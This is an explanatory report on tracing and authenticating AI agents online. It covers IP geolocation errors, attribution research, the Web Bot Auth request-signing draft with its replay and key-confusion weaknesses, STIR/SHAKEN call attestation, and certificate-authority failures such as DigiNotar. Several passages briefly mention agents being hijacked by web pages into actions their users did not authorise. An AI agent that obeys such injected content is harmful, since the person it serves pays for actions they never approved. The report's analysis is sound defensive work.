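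People without access to a provider's records often use a geolocation database, which estimates where an internet address is. Kashmir Hill's investigation, which The Week reprinted as *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell*, describes how one such database led people to the wrong place. When MaxMind, a mapping company, could locate an address only to the United States, it placed the address at 38°N 97°W, a round-numbered point near the middle of the country that was in the front yard of a rented farmhouse near Potwin, Kansas. By 2016 more than 600 million addresses pointed there. For years FBI agents, tax collectors, ambulance crews and angry strangers came to the farm, until the sheriff put up a sign telling people to call him first.

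MaxMind's co-founder said the company had always advertised the data as accurate to a city or postal code, and had not expected anyone to use it to find a household. But the coordinates looked as exact as those of a known location. Andrews (2016) reports in *How a quiet US home wound up with 600 million IP addresses* that MaxMind moved the default point to a lake and that the tenants sued.

Courts have had to decide how much a correct trace proves. The owner of the film *The Cobbler* found that someone at an address in Portland, Oregon, was sharing it illegally. After sending 400 notices and getting no reply, the owner subpoenaed Comcast and learned that the subscriber was Thomas Gonzales, according to Project DISCO's *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales Provides Additional Clarity on Contributory Infringement* (2018). Residents and visitors at an adult care home could use the connection, as DWW notes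 in *US Court of Appeals Rules Copyright Owners Need More Than an IP Address*.

A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in August 2018. According to Justia's summary of *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), the judges held that being the registered subscriber does not by itself support a reasonable inference that someone infringed copyright, because several people and devices may use one connection. They also held that Gonzales was not liable for failing to police his connection unless he had encouraged the infringement. The ruling concerns what a copyright owner must allege to start a case, so an address can still be good evidence alongside other evidence.

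### Whether a name is what the victim needs

Clark and Landau were responding to proposals to mark packets with a personal identifier, like a licence plate, that any observer on the network could read. They argue that it would seldom help, because different victims need different information. During a flood of traffic, a website has to block machines and has no use for their owners' names. It can also tolerate a few mistakes, since an innocent machine loses access only briefly. After a crime, the police do need to identify a person, but an FBI agent quoted in the paper valued an address mainly as a way to find a physical location and get a search warrant. The evidence that persuades a jury tends to come from the search and from tracing the money.

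Multi-stage attacks are harder to trace. Suppose an attacker at computer A breaks into B, uses B to break into C, and attacks D from there. D's owner sees traffic from C, and a personal identifier attached to it would identify C's owner, who is another victim. Breaking into a computer usually bypasses any exchange of credentials, so the attacker does not have to present an identity that would lead to A. Investigators have to work backwards through machine addresses and connection records, and an attacker can choose B and C in countries that will not cooperate.

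This argument is most convincing for espionage and large attacks, the workshop's main concern, and less so for everyday wrongs. Clark and Landau accept that tracing an address to a subscriber is practical when only one machine is involved and the law provides for it, as American record companies had shown. They were writing shortly before the address shortage made it so common for subscribers to share an address. They prefer that each service decide how much identification to ask for and keep the answer between itself and the user. A bank would ask for a lot, and a medical information site for none. An agent ID that a site can request fits this advice much better than one that every network along the way can read.

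### Degrees of certainty

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution gradually reduces uncertainty rather than simply succeeding or failing, and that some questions remain more uncertain than others. Traces on a machine can often establish how an intruder got in, but working out who ordered the intrusion, and why, depends on evidence from elsewhere and on judgement. Rid and Buchanan cite Clark and Landau as an example of the view that attribution fails, which is somewhat unfair because Clark and Landau call that conclusion too pessimistic.

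Their main example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American military, energy and space agency computers that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. The investigators attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. In a later case, US prosecutors noted that the hackers' control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time.

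Inquiries like these are expensive, and Rid and Buchanan observe that the damage done often determines how much anyone spends on them. A dispute over a $2,400 laptop would not justify aerial photographs. In most disputes about agents, the evidence will be whatever the parties happened to log.

Using many kinds of evidence also helps investigators detect planted clues. On 9 February 2018, the Olympic Destroyer malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of it contained a *Rich header*, a list that Microsoft's software adds to a program of the tools used to build it. The header exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

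In Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header*, analysts at the security company Kaspersky compared the header with the rest of the program. The header indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, but the program referred to a system file that did not exist when that version came out, and it contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. They concluded that the attackers had copied the header to make the malware look like the work of Lazarus. They also found a second copy of the malware, apparently compiled in haste soon after the attack, with a genuine header.

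Detecting the fake did not reveal who had made it. Rascagneres and Lee, in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, found the evidence contradictory and warned against attributing attacks from software alone. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency over this and other attacks. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* names two of them as developers of parts of Olympic Destroyer. No court has tested these accusations. The indictment also alleges that the group made its code look like Lazarus's, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy.

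The attackers could copy the header because it contained no secret. An agent's browser fingerprint contains no secret either, so a careful impostor could copy it and get another company's agent blamed. A signed agent ID is harder to fake, but an attacker who hijacks the agent could use its real ID.

### From an agent's ID to its operator's logs

A working agent ID would let Ana's shop skip much of this. The shop would send the operator the identifier that came with the order, and the operator could look up the session and the account without asking an internet provider. The operator might also hold evidence that no provider has, such as the user's instructions, the pages the agent read and whether anyone approved the purchase. Those records could show whether a web page had hijacked the agent, but not whether Ana or her son was holding the phone. The reasoning in *Cobbler Nevada* suggests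 that a court should be slow to assume that the account holder gave the instruction.

All of this depends on what records the operator made, how long it kept them and whether it will hand them over. The operator may be the party that has to pay for the laptop, in which case its own logs are evidence against it. Clark and Landau foresaw that a party to a dispute might falsify its records, and suggested using cryptography or a trusted witness to guard against this. For example, an operator could give an outside party a fingerprint of each day's log, so that any later change could be detected.

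The history of RFC 6302 suggests that a standard for agent IDs should also specify what to log. An agent can send several requests in one second, so a timestamp to the second may not identify the one in dispute. A random number in each signed request would identify it, provided that both sides record the number.

A trace is more likely to fail when the chain is longer. Clark and Landau describe a case where service A asks B for something and B uses C to do it. C can identify only B, so if something goes wrong, C complains to B, and B complains to A. An agent that delegates work to other agents creates the same arrangement, and the complaint gets through only if every operator in the chain has kept its records and responds. If each of three operators does so 90% of the time, independently of the others, the trace succeeds in 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

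### Agents that people run themselves

Some capable models are *open-weight*, meaning the developer has published the weights so anyone can download and run them. If a suspect ran an agent on such a model at home, only the suspect has records of the session. The agent could sign its requests with a key its owner made, which would let a site recognise the agent when it returned, but the key would not identify the owner, who could replace it in seconds.

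The shop would then have to trace an IP address, with all the weaknesses of that older method. This should often be enough to find a household whose agent bought something by mistake, but it will seldom find someone who sends the agent's traffic through a stranger's home in another country. People who rent a server for their agent fall in between because, as Rid and Buchanan note, a server rental company may have registration details and logs. How useful those records are depends on whether the customer gave a real name.

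If this is right, agent IDs will work best for agents whose operators are already fairly easy to find. For the rest, other evidence will matter more, and the amount available depends on the harm. Someone who orders a laptop with a stolen card has to give a delivery address, but an agent that harasses people or copies a website leaves none, and may leave no payment record either.

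## Signing requests and calls

A shop can ask an agent's operator for records only if it knows who the operator is, and a name that anyone can copy may lead it to the wrong company. Signatures make the name much harder to copy. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, would have crawlers and AI agents sign their requests. American telephone companies have been signing calls for more than five years, and their record shows what happens when a signer vouches for a paying customer.

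### How an agent signs a web request

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a September draft for an IETF working group, describes the protocol. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. They want a website to be able to recognise an agent it has dealt with before, even if the two made no arrangement in advance. That rules out shared passwords, because an agent would have to agree on one with every site. They also find published IP addresses inadequate. Many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to somebody else, and an operator that buys its own block pays a lot and may inherit a previous owner's bad reputation.

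Suppose the company behind Ana's agent owns the domain shophelper.example. The protocol then works like this:

1. The company generates a private key and a public key.
2. It puts the public key in a file, the *key directory*, at a fixed location on its domain. It serves the file over an encrypted connection, so the domain's web certificate shows where the file came from.
3. Before the agent sends a request, its software writes a short text containing the parts of the request it wants to protect, called the *covered components*. These must include either the website's host name or the full address of the page, as well as the location of the key directory. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the public key.
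4. The software signs this text with the private key and sends the request with three extra headers.
5. The shop's software reads the headers and fetches the key directory, unless it already has a recent copy. It picks out the key that matches the fingerprint.
6. It rebuilds the short text from the request it received, checks the signature against it and makes sure that the signature has not expired.

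The laptop order might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://shophelper.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1790000000; expires=1790003600;
    keyid="k7Qe..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Rt9x...:

{"item": "laptop-14", "quantity": 1}
```

| Part | Meaning |
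|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The domain where the shop will find the key directory |
| Signature-Input, in parentheses | The covered components, here the host name (which the standard calls "@authority") and the Signature-Agent header |
| created, expires | Times in seconds since 1970: 14:13:20 UTC on 21 September 2026, and one hour later |
| keyid | The fingerprint of the public key |
| tag | A marker that this is a Web Bot Auth signature |
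| Signature | The signature itself |
| sig1 | A label that connects the three headers, since a request can carry several signatures |

The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

Sometimes the shop cannot complete the check, for instance because ShopHelper's server is down and the shop has no copy of the key. Meunier and Major advise sites to handle such a request with their existing bot defences, rather than treat it as verified or forged. Most requests are unsigned, so a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature.

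The shop also has to remember which domain each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at evil.example and sends the shop a correctly signed request, and the shop stores the key. The attacker then uses the same key to sign a second request that names shophelper.example in the Signature-Agent header. A shop that looked keys up by fingerprint alone would find the attacker's key, confirm the signature and attribute the request to ShopHelper. ShopHelper could not detect or stop this, because the shop would never fetch ShopHelper's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the directory's address and the key together.

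### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone signed the covered components with a private key that matches a public key published at shophelper.example. This improves on user-agent strings and browser fingerprints, which an impostor can copy. Because the identifier is the address of the key directory, the company can replace its keys regularly and keep its reputation.

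Meunier and Major state that a valid signature leaves three things open: which company or person runs the agent, whether it means any harm, and whether it has permission to do what it asks.

The signature identifies only a domain, and the shop must find out by other means which company owns it. A scammer who registered shophelper-orders.example could produce valid signatures too.

A scraper can sign its requests as easily as anyone else, and a hijacked agent will continue to sign its requests. An operator that has ruined the reputation of one domain can start again under another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this because it is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

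The protocol does not authenticate human users and leaves delegation to other standards, so Ana's shop would still not know what she had permitted. An agent that uses a browser hosted by another company can send two signatures, one from each company. The browser company's signature shows only that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent company's signature, not that the agent had authorized the browser to act for it.

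### Replaying a signature

The signature on the laptop order covers the host name, the location of the key directory, the times and the key's fingerprint. It doesn't cover the path, "/orders", or the item and quantity in the body. Until 15:13:20, anyone who obtains the three headers can attach them to a different request to shop.example, and the check will succeed.

The connection is encrypted, so strangers on the network cannot normally read the headers, but the company that filters the shop's traffic can, and so can anyone with access to detailed logs. Some operators might also give their users a ready-made signature to paste into other tools, a practice the draft warns against. A thief with the headers could scrape the shop's catalogue in ShopHelper's name. If the shop responded by blocking ShopHelper, honest customers would lose the use of their agent. The thief could not use the headers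 at another shop, because the signature covers the host name, and he could not spend Ana's money without her login.

The signature is also poor evidence in the dispute because it covers so little. ShopHelper's operator could point out that it doesn't show that the agent ordered a laptop.

The draft allows stronger protection but does not require it. An agent can also sign the method (here POST), the path and the query string. To protect the body, it must add a header containing a hash of the body and sign that too. Most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body, and requiring a hash would force software to hold each body in memory before sending it. Signing the full address can make verification fail when a server along the way reorders part of it.

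Shorter expiry times help limit replays but make the system more sensitive to clock errors. A random number that works only once would stop replays altogether, but all the shop's servers would have to share a record of the numbers already used. The draft leaves that choice to the site. Agents also have a small incentive to reuse signatures, because web connections can compress a repeated header.

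For a crawler that reads public pages, a signature over the host name is probably good enough. A shop that takes orders should require a signature that covers the path and body and includes a single-use number.

### How American phone companies sign calls

Caller ID has the same weakness as the source address on an internet packet. The calling side supplies the number the recipient sees, so a fraudster can supply a bank's number. Phone companies cannot block every call that displays a different line's number, because a business may legitimately display its main number on calls from other lines.

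The American remedy is a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires phone companies to use them on the parts of their networks that carry calls as internet data. The last major deadline was 30 June 2023, according to TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023).

The *originating provider*, the company that puts a customer's call on the network, signs a record and sends it with the call. The record contains the calling number, the provider's identity and an *attestation level*, a letter showing how much the provider claims to know about the caller. The *terminating provider*, which serves the person being called, checks the signature and may use the attestation level to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

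| Level | What the signing provider claims |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's right to use the number |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the right to use the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

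Under STIR/SHAKEN, a provider asserts that the calling number is genuine only when it gives the call an A-level attestation. To sign any call, the provider needs a certificate from one of 11 approved certificate authorities. Before it can get that certificate, it must obtain a token under rules set by an industry body, the Governance Authority. This makes STIR/SHAKEN much more tightly organised than Web Bot Auth, where anyone with a domain can start signing.

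### The record in 2026

The available statistics come mostly from companies that sell to phone companies. TransNexus, which makes software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, counts the calls that arrive at hundreds of providers using its products. The table uses data from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) and its later posts for June, July and August. The "top ten robocall signers" are the ten providers with the highest percentage of robocalls among the calls they signed, so the companies may differ each month.

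| | April | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that arrived with a signature | 42.3% | 48.8% | 54.3% | 54.8% |
| Calls that arrived with an A | 27.6% | 30.8% | 33.7% | 33.8% |
| Robocalls among A-level calls | – | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Robocalls among C-level calls | – | 8.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Share of calls by top ten robocall signers that had an A | 63.8% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 71% |

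The share of signed calls reached 54.8% in August, the highest TransNexus had recorded in more than five years, but this was three years after the last major deadline. Many calls lose their signature on the way because they pass through older telephone equipment that cannot carry the signed record. TransNexus thinks this explains why the number of authorized signers rose in the spring while the share of signed calls fell.

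TNS (2026), a company that sells call analysis, reported that 85% of traffic between the seven largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of traffic between smaller carriers. It attributes the gap to smaller carriers being slow to replace old equipment, and in the same announcement it advertises a service that replaces such equipment. The rate for the largest carriers appears to have leveled off, since TNS (2024) also reported 85% for 2023.

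The attestation levels do carry information, since a C-level call in August was almost five times as likely as an A-level call to be a robocall. But A-level calls are so much more common that they still accounted for roughly 39% of the robocalls with a known level. Out of every 10,000 calls arriving in August, about 3,380 had an A, 570 a B and 800 a C. At TransNexus' robocall rates for each level, these would include about 54, 22 and 62 robocalls, respectively. The calculation is approximate because the three levels add up to only 47.5% of calls, and TransNexus does not explain the difference from 54.8%.

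The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites similar evidence from other companies and trade groups. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, reported that 48% of illegal calls had an A. The American Bankers Association and others examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. This is less damning than the same share of A's would be, because a provider that gives a call a B makes no claim about the number.

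TNS provided a cleaner test using calls from invalid numbers, which should never receive an A-level attestation. In the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller carriers gave one to 57%.

### Why bad calls got good signatures

Suppose a swindler buys service from a small provider and displays a bank's number, and the provider signs the call with an A. The terminating provider can confirm that the certificate is valid, that the small provider signed the record and that nobody has changed the number since. But it cannot check whether the swindler has any right to the bank's number. The evidence for that is in the small provider's customer files, so the recipient still has to trust the small provider even though the cryptography worked.

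The small provider also has a reason to give calls high attestation ratings. Numeracle told the FCC that originating carriers earn money by traffic volume, whether or not the calls are legitimate. A strict provider would lose customers to a lax one, and a low rating can make a customer's calls more likely to be blocked or labelled as spam.

The standard let each provider decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number. In the best-known case, the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A attestation to 3,978 robocalls that displayed a false number and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

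Some providers lack the information to vouch fully for a call. A business may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which has no record of the assignment. A provider that sells service through a chain of resellers may never learn who the caller is. An honest provider gives these calls a lower attestation level, but that can hurt a legitimate customer.

The FCC first calls vague criteria the primary cause of improper attestations, then says the main driver is dishonest providers. The second explanation fits the evidence better because the abuse is so concentrated. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. Dishonest providers had little to fear from the Governance Authority, which told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently withdrawn signing tokens only over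 unpaid fees or missing revenue data.

Even an accurate A doesn't show what the caller intends. A *SIM box* is a device that holds many mobile SIM cards and places calls through them, so fraudulent calls enter the network as ordinary mobile calls. TNS counts the A on such calls as a failure of attestation, but the A may be correct if the number really belongs to the SIM card. It means less than many recipients assume, as does a valid Web Bot Auth signature.

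### What the FCC proposed

In May 2026, the FCC proposed to make providers answer for the companies whose calls they accept. They already had to take reasonable steps against suppliers of large volumes of illegal calls. The new duty would apply to all illegal calls and specify what a provider has to do before it signs or renews an agreement:

- collect information about the upstream company, including a real business address, identity documents for its leaders, the names of anyone who owns 10% or more, and any criminal or regulatory investigations in the past five years;
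- verify that information and review the company's compliance with the rules;
- monitor the company's traffic and respond to signs of trouble.

The rules would take effect at least a year after the FCC published them, and providers would also have to review their existing suppliers within the following six months. The FCC argues that checking providers is more practical than checking callers. About 10,900 providers were registered in its robocall database in April 2026, while the country has 471 million retail telephone connections.

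A second group of proposals would write the three attestation levels into federal rules. A provider could give an A only if it had met its legal duties to know its customer and had verified the link between the customer and the number. It could establish that link by having assigned the number itself or, in some cases, through a *delegate certificate*, a signed statement from the company that assigned it. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, as in the Lingo case, would no longer be enough.

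The FCC would also require the Governance Authority to look for misuse and report quarterly on its enforcement. Providers that deal directly with callers would have to choose the attestation level themselves. Providers could no longer accept unsigned calls that arrive as internet data.

Delegate certificates are the most promising of these ideas because they address the flaw directly, replacing the customer's word with a signature from the company that knows who has the number. The duties to check upstream providers still depend on companies that earn money from the traffic, although they would give the FCC a clearer basis for punishing those that ignore abuse. In November the FCC adopted separate robocall rules that tighten the conditions for internet phone companies that want direct access to American numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to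 jam mobile phones*.

### The case for signing calls

Besides the attestation level, the signed record identifies the provider that signed it, which is useful even if the level is false.

When a call has no signature, investigators trace it backwards. They ask the terminating provider which company handed it the call, then ask that company the same question, and continue until they reach the source. If five companies handled the call, they need four answers. If a signature survives the journey, investigators can see who signed the call and go straight to the originating provider or, for a call from abroad, to the American company that let it in. This should make tracing much faster, although the FCC says only in general terms that signatures support tracing and gives no figure for the time saved. The industry group that traces suspicious calls for the FCC uses the signatures in its work.

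A false A-level attestation also creates evidence against the provider that gave it. Before calls were signed, a provider could say that it had only passed on a number. By signing with an A, it makes a specific claim that a regulator can check against its customer files, as the FCC did with Lingo. Terminating providers combine the attestation levels with other data in their spam filters, so the levels can be useful without being fully reliable. The system has been better at identifying the companies that carry calls than at showing which calls are legitimate.

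### Which agent schemes share the flaw

An agent scheme has the same flaw if the signer vouches for a paying customer and the website can't independently check the claim. Whether Web Bot Auth has this flaw depends on how people use it.

A company that signs its own crawler's requests avoids the flaw because it is identifying itself. Cloudflare's public directory labels such bots "direct" and those that end users can control "intermediary". A platform that runs agents for thousands of users also avoids the flaw, as long as websites take its signature to mean only that the request came from that platform.

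Problems arise when a platform's signature is used to vouch for its customers' intentions. Browserbase, which supplies the browsers that many agents use, announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents". That is close to an A-level attestation. Browserbase earns money from those customers, and websites cannot see what Browserbase knows about them. If sites admit every agent with such a signature, platforms with lax checks will attract the customers that other platforms reject.

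Cloudflare's "Verified" label is less exposed to this problem because Cloudflare, not the signer, decides who gets it. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a bot to identify itself honestly and to behave well, for instance by following robots.txt and keeping its request rate reasonable. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* announced continuous checks on this behaviour, arguing that identity alone does not guarantee it. Cloudflare can observe bots' behaviour across many websites, whereas the phone companies' Governance Authority relied mainly on formal complaints. But Cloudflare cannot see whether an agent's user has stolen a credit card. It also has its own conflict of interest, since it sells a remote browser that competes with Browserbase's.

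With a label for a whole platform, a site also can't block one misbehaving user without blocking all the others. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single account behind a shared agent. This only partly solves the problem, because only the platform can tell whether a blocked user has come back with a new account, and the platform would rather keep the customer. A site that sees repeated abuse can still block the whole platform, which gives the platform some reason to be careful.

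How far a website can trust the agent IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed depends on who vouches for the information in them. If the operator fills in the agent's certifications and incident history, the website has to take the operator's word, just as a phone company receiving a call with an A-level attestation relies on the carrier that signed it. If the organisation that tested the agent signs the result, the website no longer depends on the operator's word, though the operator may well be paying the tester.

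Permission to buy is the easiest claim to establish without relying on the operator. Ana's phone could sign a statement that her agent may spend up to $2,400 on a laptop, and the shop could check it much as a phone company checks a delegate certificate. The shop would still need a reliable way to know that the signing key was Ana's.

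## Who vouches for a name: certificate authorities

With Web Bot Auth, a shop relies on the web certificate for ShopHelper's domain to confirm that it has fetched ShopHelper's real key. If an attacker had a false certificate for that domain and could redirect the shop's traffic, he could give the shop his own key and then sign requests as ShopHelper. Websites have depended on certificates since the 1990s, and some of the organisations that issue them have failed publicly.

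### How a browser checks a website

Every browser relies on a *root store*, a list of CAs and their public keys that the maker of the browser or the operating system has decided to trust. Suppose ShopHelper wants a certificate for shophelper.example:

1. The company generates a key pair and sends the public key and the domain name to a CA.
2. The CA sends back a random string and asks the company to put it in a file on the website or in the domain's DNS records. (DNS, the domain name system, is the directory that turns names into IP addresses.)
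3. If the CA finds the string there, it signs a certificate containing the name, the public key and an expiry date. It normally signs with an intermediate key that its root key has certified, so that it can keep the root key offline.
4. When a browser connects, the website's server sends the certificates and proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. The browser follows the signatures up to a CA in its root store, and compares the name in the certificate with the name in the address.

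The result is a *domain-validated* (DV) certificate. It shows that whoever requested it controlled the domain at the time.

The root store does not normally limit a CA to particular names. A small Dutch CA can sign a certificate for google.com, and a browser that trusts the CA will accept it. Buying certificates from a careful CA does not protect Google from this, because an attacker can break into a different one. If a browser trusted 100 CAs and each had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 63%. A domain owner can publish a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to issue for the domain, but the CA is responsible for checking that record, so an intruder inside the CA can skip the check.

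### DigiNotar

A group of Dutch notaries set up DigiNotar in 1998. It issued certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for Dutch government services. The security company Fox-IT investigated DigiNotar's collapse. According to its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network with the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

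DigiNotar kept its CA servers in a highly secured room, but the intruder didn't need to enter it. According to Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, the servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was easy to guess by brute force. The investigators identified 531 false certificates, including some in the names of Google, Facebook, Skype, Twitter, the CIA, Mossad and the anonymity network Tor.

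DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when an automatic test that compared issued certificates with office records started working again. The company revoked the false certificates it could find, and by the end of the month its staff thought they had contained the incident. They had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's subdomains and whose serial number did not appear in the CA system's records.

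From 4 August somebody used that certificate on a massive scale in Iran. The attacker probably planted false answers in DNS servers, which sent people trying to reach Gmail to a machine the attacker controlled. That machine presented the DigiNotar certificate, and most browsers accepted it. The attacker could then read people's email, steal their passwords and login cookies, and use their mailboxes to reset their passwords on other services.

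Investigators could estimate the number of victims because many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid, and the server logged these queries. The queries came from 298,140 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Fox-IT sampled the rest and found mostly relays that people use to hide their location. Hoogstraaten and colleagues call the address count a very rough approximation of the number of users, since people share addresses and some older browsers never sent the query.

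On 28 August, 49 days after the first false certificate was issued, a user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome would not let him open Gmail. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, known as *pinning*, and the false one failed it. It was lucky that his browser and the website came from the same company.

Within days Mozilla, which makes Firefox, permanently removed DigiNotar from its root store. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had known about false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody could say how many existed, and people were using them in real attacks. A few months earlier, an intruder had obtained false certificates from Comodo, a much larger CA, and left the same signature text that Fox-IT later found at DigiNotar. Comodo reported the breach at once, and Mozilla kept Comodo in its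 root store.

At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for government services, then withdrew the exemption when the government concluded from its own audit that it could not vouch for them. Mozilla (2011) explained in a security advisory that deleting DigiNotar's root key was not enough. Another CA might also have signed DigiNotar's certificates, so Firefox had to distrust them explicitly. A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

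The intruder had full control of the machines that held DigiNotar's logs and had deleted or altered records on them, so nobody could compile a complete list of false certificates to block. The only safe choice was to stop trusting the company altogether.

### A public record of certificates

DigiNotar's failure led to *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs run by organisations other than the CA that issued the certificate. A log works like this:

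1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA submits its contents to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry within a fixed time.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the certificate.
4. The log computes a fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint covers the whole log. The operator signs and publishes that top fingerprint.
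5. A browser that enforces the system rejects any certificate without timestamps from at least two logs.
6. Domain owners, or companies they pay, search the logs for certificates they did not request.

Suppose a log has four entries, with fingerprints A, B, C and D. The operator combines A with B to get E, C with D to get F, and E with F to get the top fingerprint. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies D and E. Anyone with the certificate can compute C, then F, then the top fingerprint, and compare the result with the published one. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 fingerprints. If the operator later changed or removed an old entry, the top fingerprint would no longer match.

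The system cannot stop a CA from issuing a false certificate. But under it, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to put the Google certificate in a public log, where Google could find it, or browsers would have rejected it.

A mistake by Fina, a Croatian CA, shows how much depends on somebody reading the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without asking Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service at that address. Fina said it had been testing its systems and had entered the wrong addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) found no sign that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

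The certificates were in public logs, yet more than 18 months passed before anyone reported them. Cloudflare operates logs and sells alerts based on them, but its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. The alerts also produced too many results for staff to review, so Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its domains. It misjudged two private reports from outsiders in September 2025. It acted after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a public message to a Mozilla mailing list, noted that three of the certificates were still valid.

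The root stores of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not include Fina by default, but Microsoft's did. Most DNS software doesn't require a certificate to be in a log, so Cloudflare called the discovery lucky.

In Web Bot Auth, a shop's server fetches agents' keys with ordinary server software, which may trust more certificate authorities than a browser does and may accept certificates that aren't in any log. Shops should configure that software to apply the same certificate rules as the strictest browsers. Agent operators should watch the logs for their own domains and keep alerts few enough that someone reads them.

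### Removing an issuer

Mozilla could drop DigiNotar in a few days because few websites outside the Netherlands depended on it. Symantec's certificates, sold under brands including VeriSign, GeoTrust and Thawte, were far more common. In January 2017, a message to a Mozilla newsgroup drew attention to a set of questionable Symantec certificates. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without adequate oversight and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations.

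Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages. Chrome first stopped accepting certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017, then rejected those from before June 2016, which the Chrome team considered the riskiest. The rest were due to stop working in October 2018, 21 months after the newsgroup message. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, rather than rebuild it.

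Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) attributes Chrome's decision to stop trusting new Entrust certificates to six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, not to a break-in. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after a cut-off of 11 November 2024 but continue to accept older ones until they expired, which gave websites time to switch. Chrome determined a certificate's age from the timestamps in the transparency logs, so Entrust could not have avoided the cut-off by backdating certificates. Mozilla also dropped Entrust. Cloudflare noted that Entrust then arranged to provide certificates through another CA, SSL.com, so it could keep its customers even though it could no longer vouch for websites itself.

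This record of discipline is much stronger than that of the Governance Authority in American telephony. Browser makers don't depend on CAs for income, and their users suffer when a CA fails. They can reject a certificate through a software update, without a court order. Most importantly, a website can get a new certificate from another CA if browsers stop trusting its current one, so punishing a CA doesn't have to put its customers out of business. Even so, browser makers gave large CAs much more time than they gave DigiNotar.

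### Proof of a domain and proof of a company

A DV certificate for shophelper.example doesn't show which company is behind the domain. From 2007, CAs sold *extended validation* (EV) certificates to fill that gap. The CA checked that the applicant was a registered company, which took days or weeks and cost extra, and most browsers showed the company's name next to the web address. Customers who saw "PayPal, Inc." were supposed to know they were on the right site, and to become suspicious if the name was missing.

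The security researcher Ian Carroll tested this in 2017. He registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, although the well-known payment company of that name is incorporated in Delaware. Comodo then sold him an EV certificate. Willison's *12th December 2017* (2017) puts the cost at $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate. Carroll, quoted in Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018), said the whole process took less than an hour of his time. Apple's Safari browser showed the company name in place of the web address, so a fraudster with such a certificate would not have needed a convincing domain.

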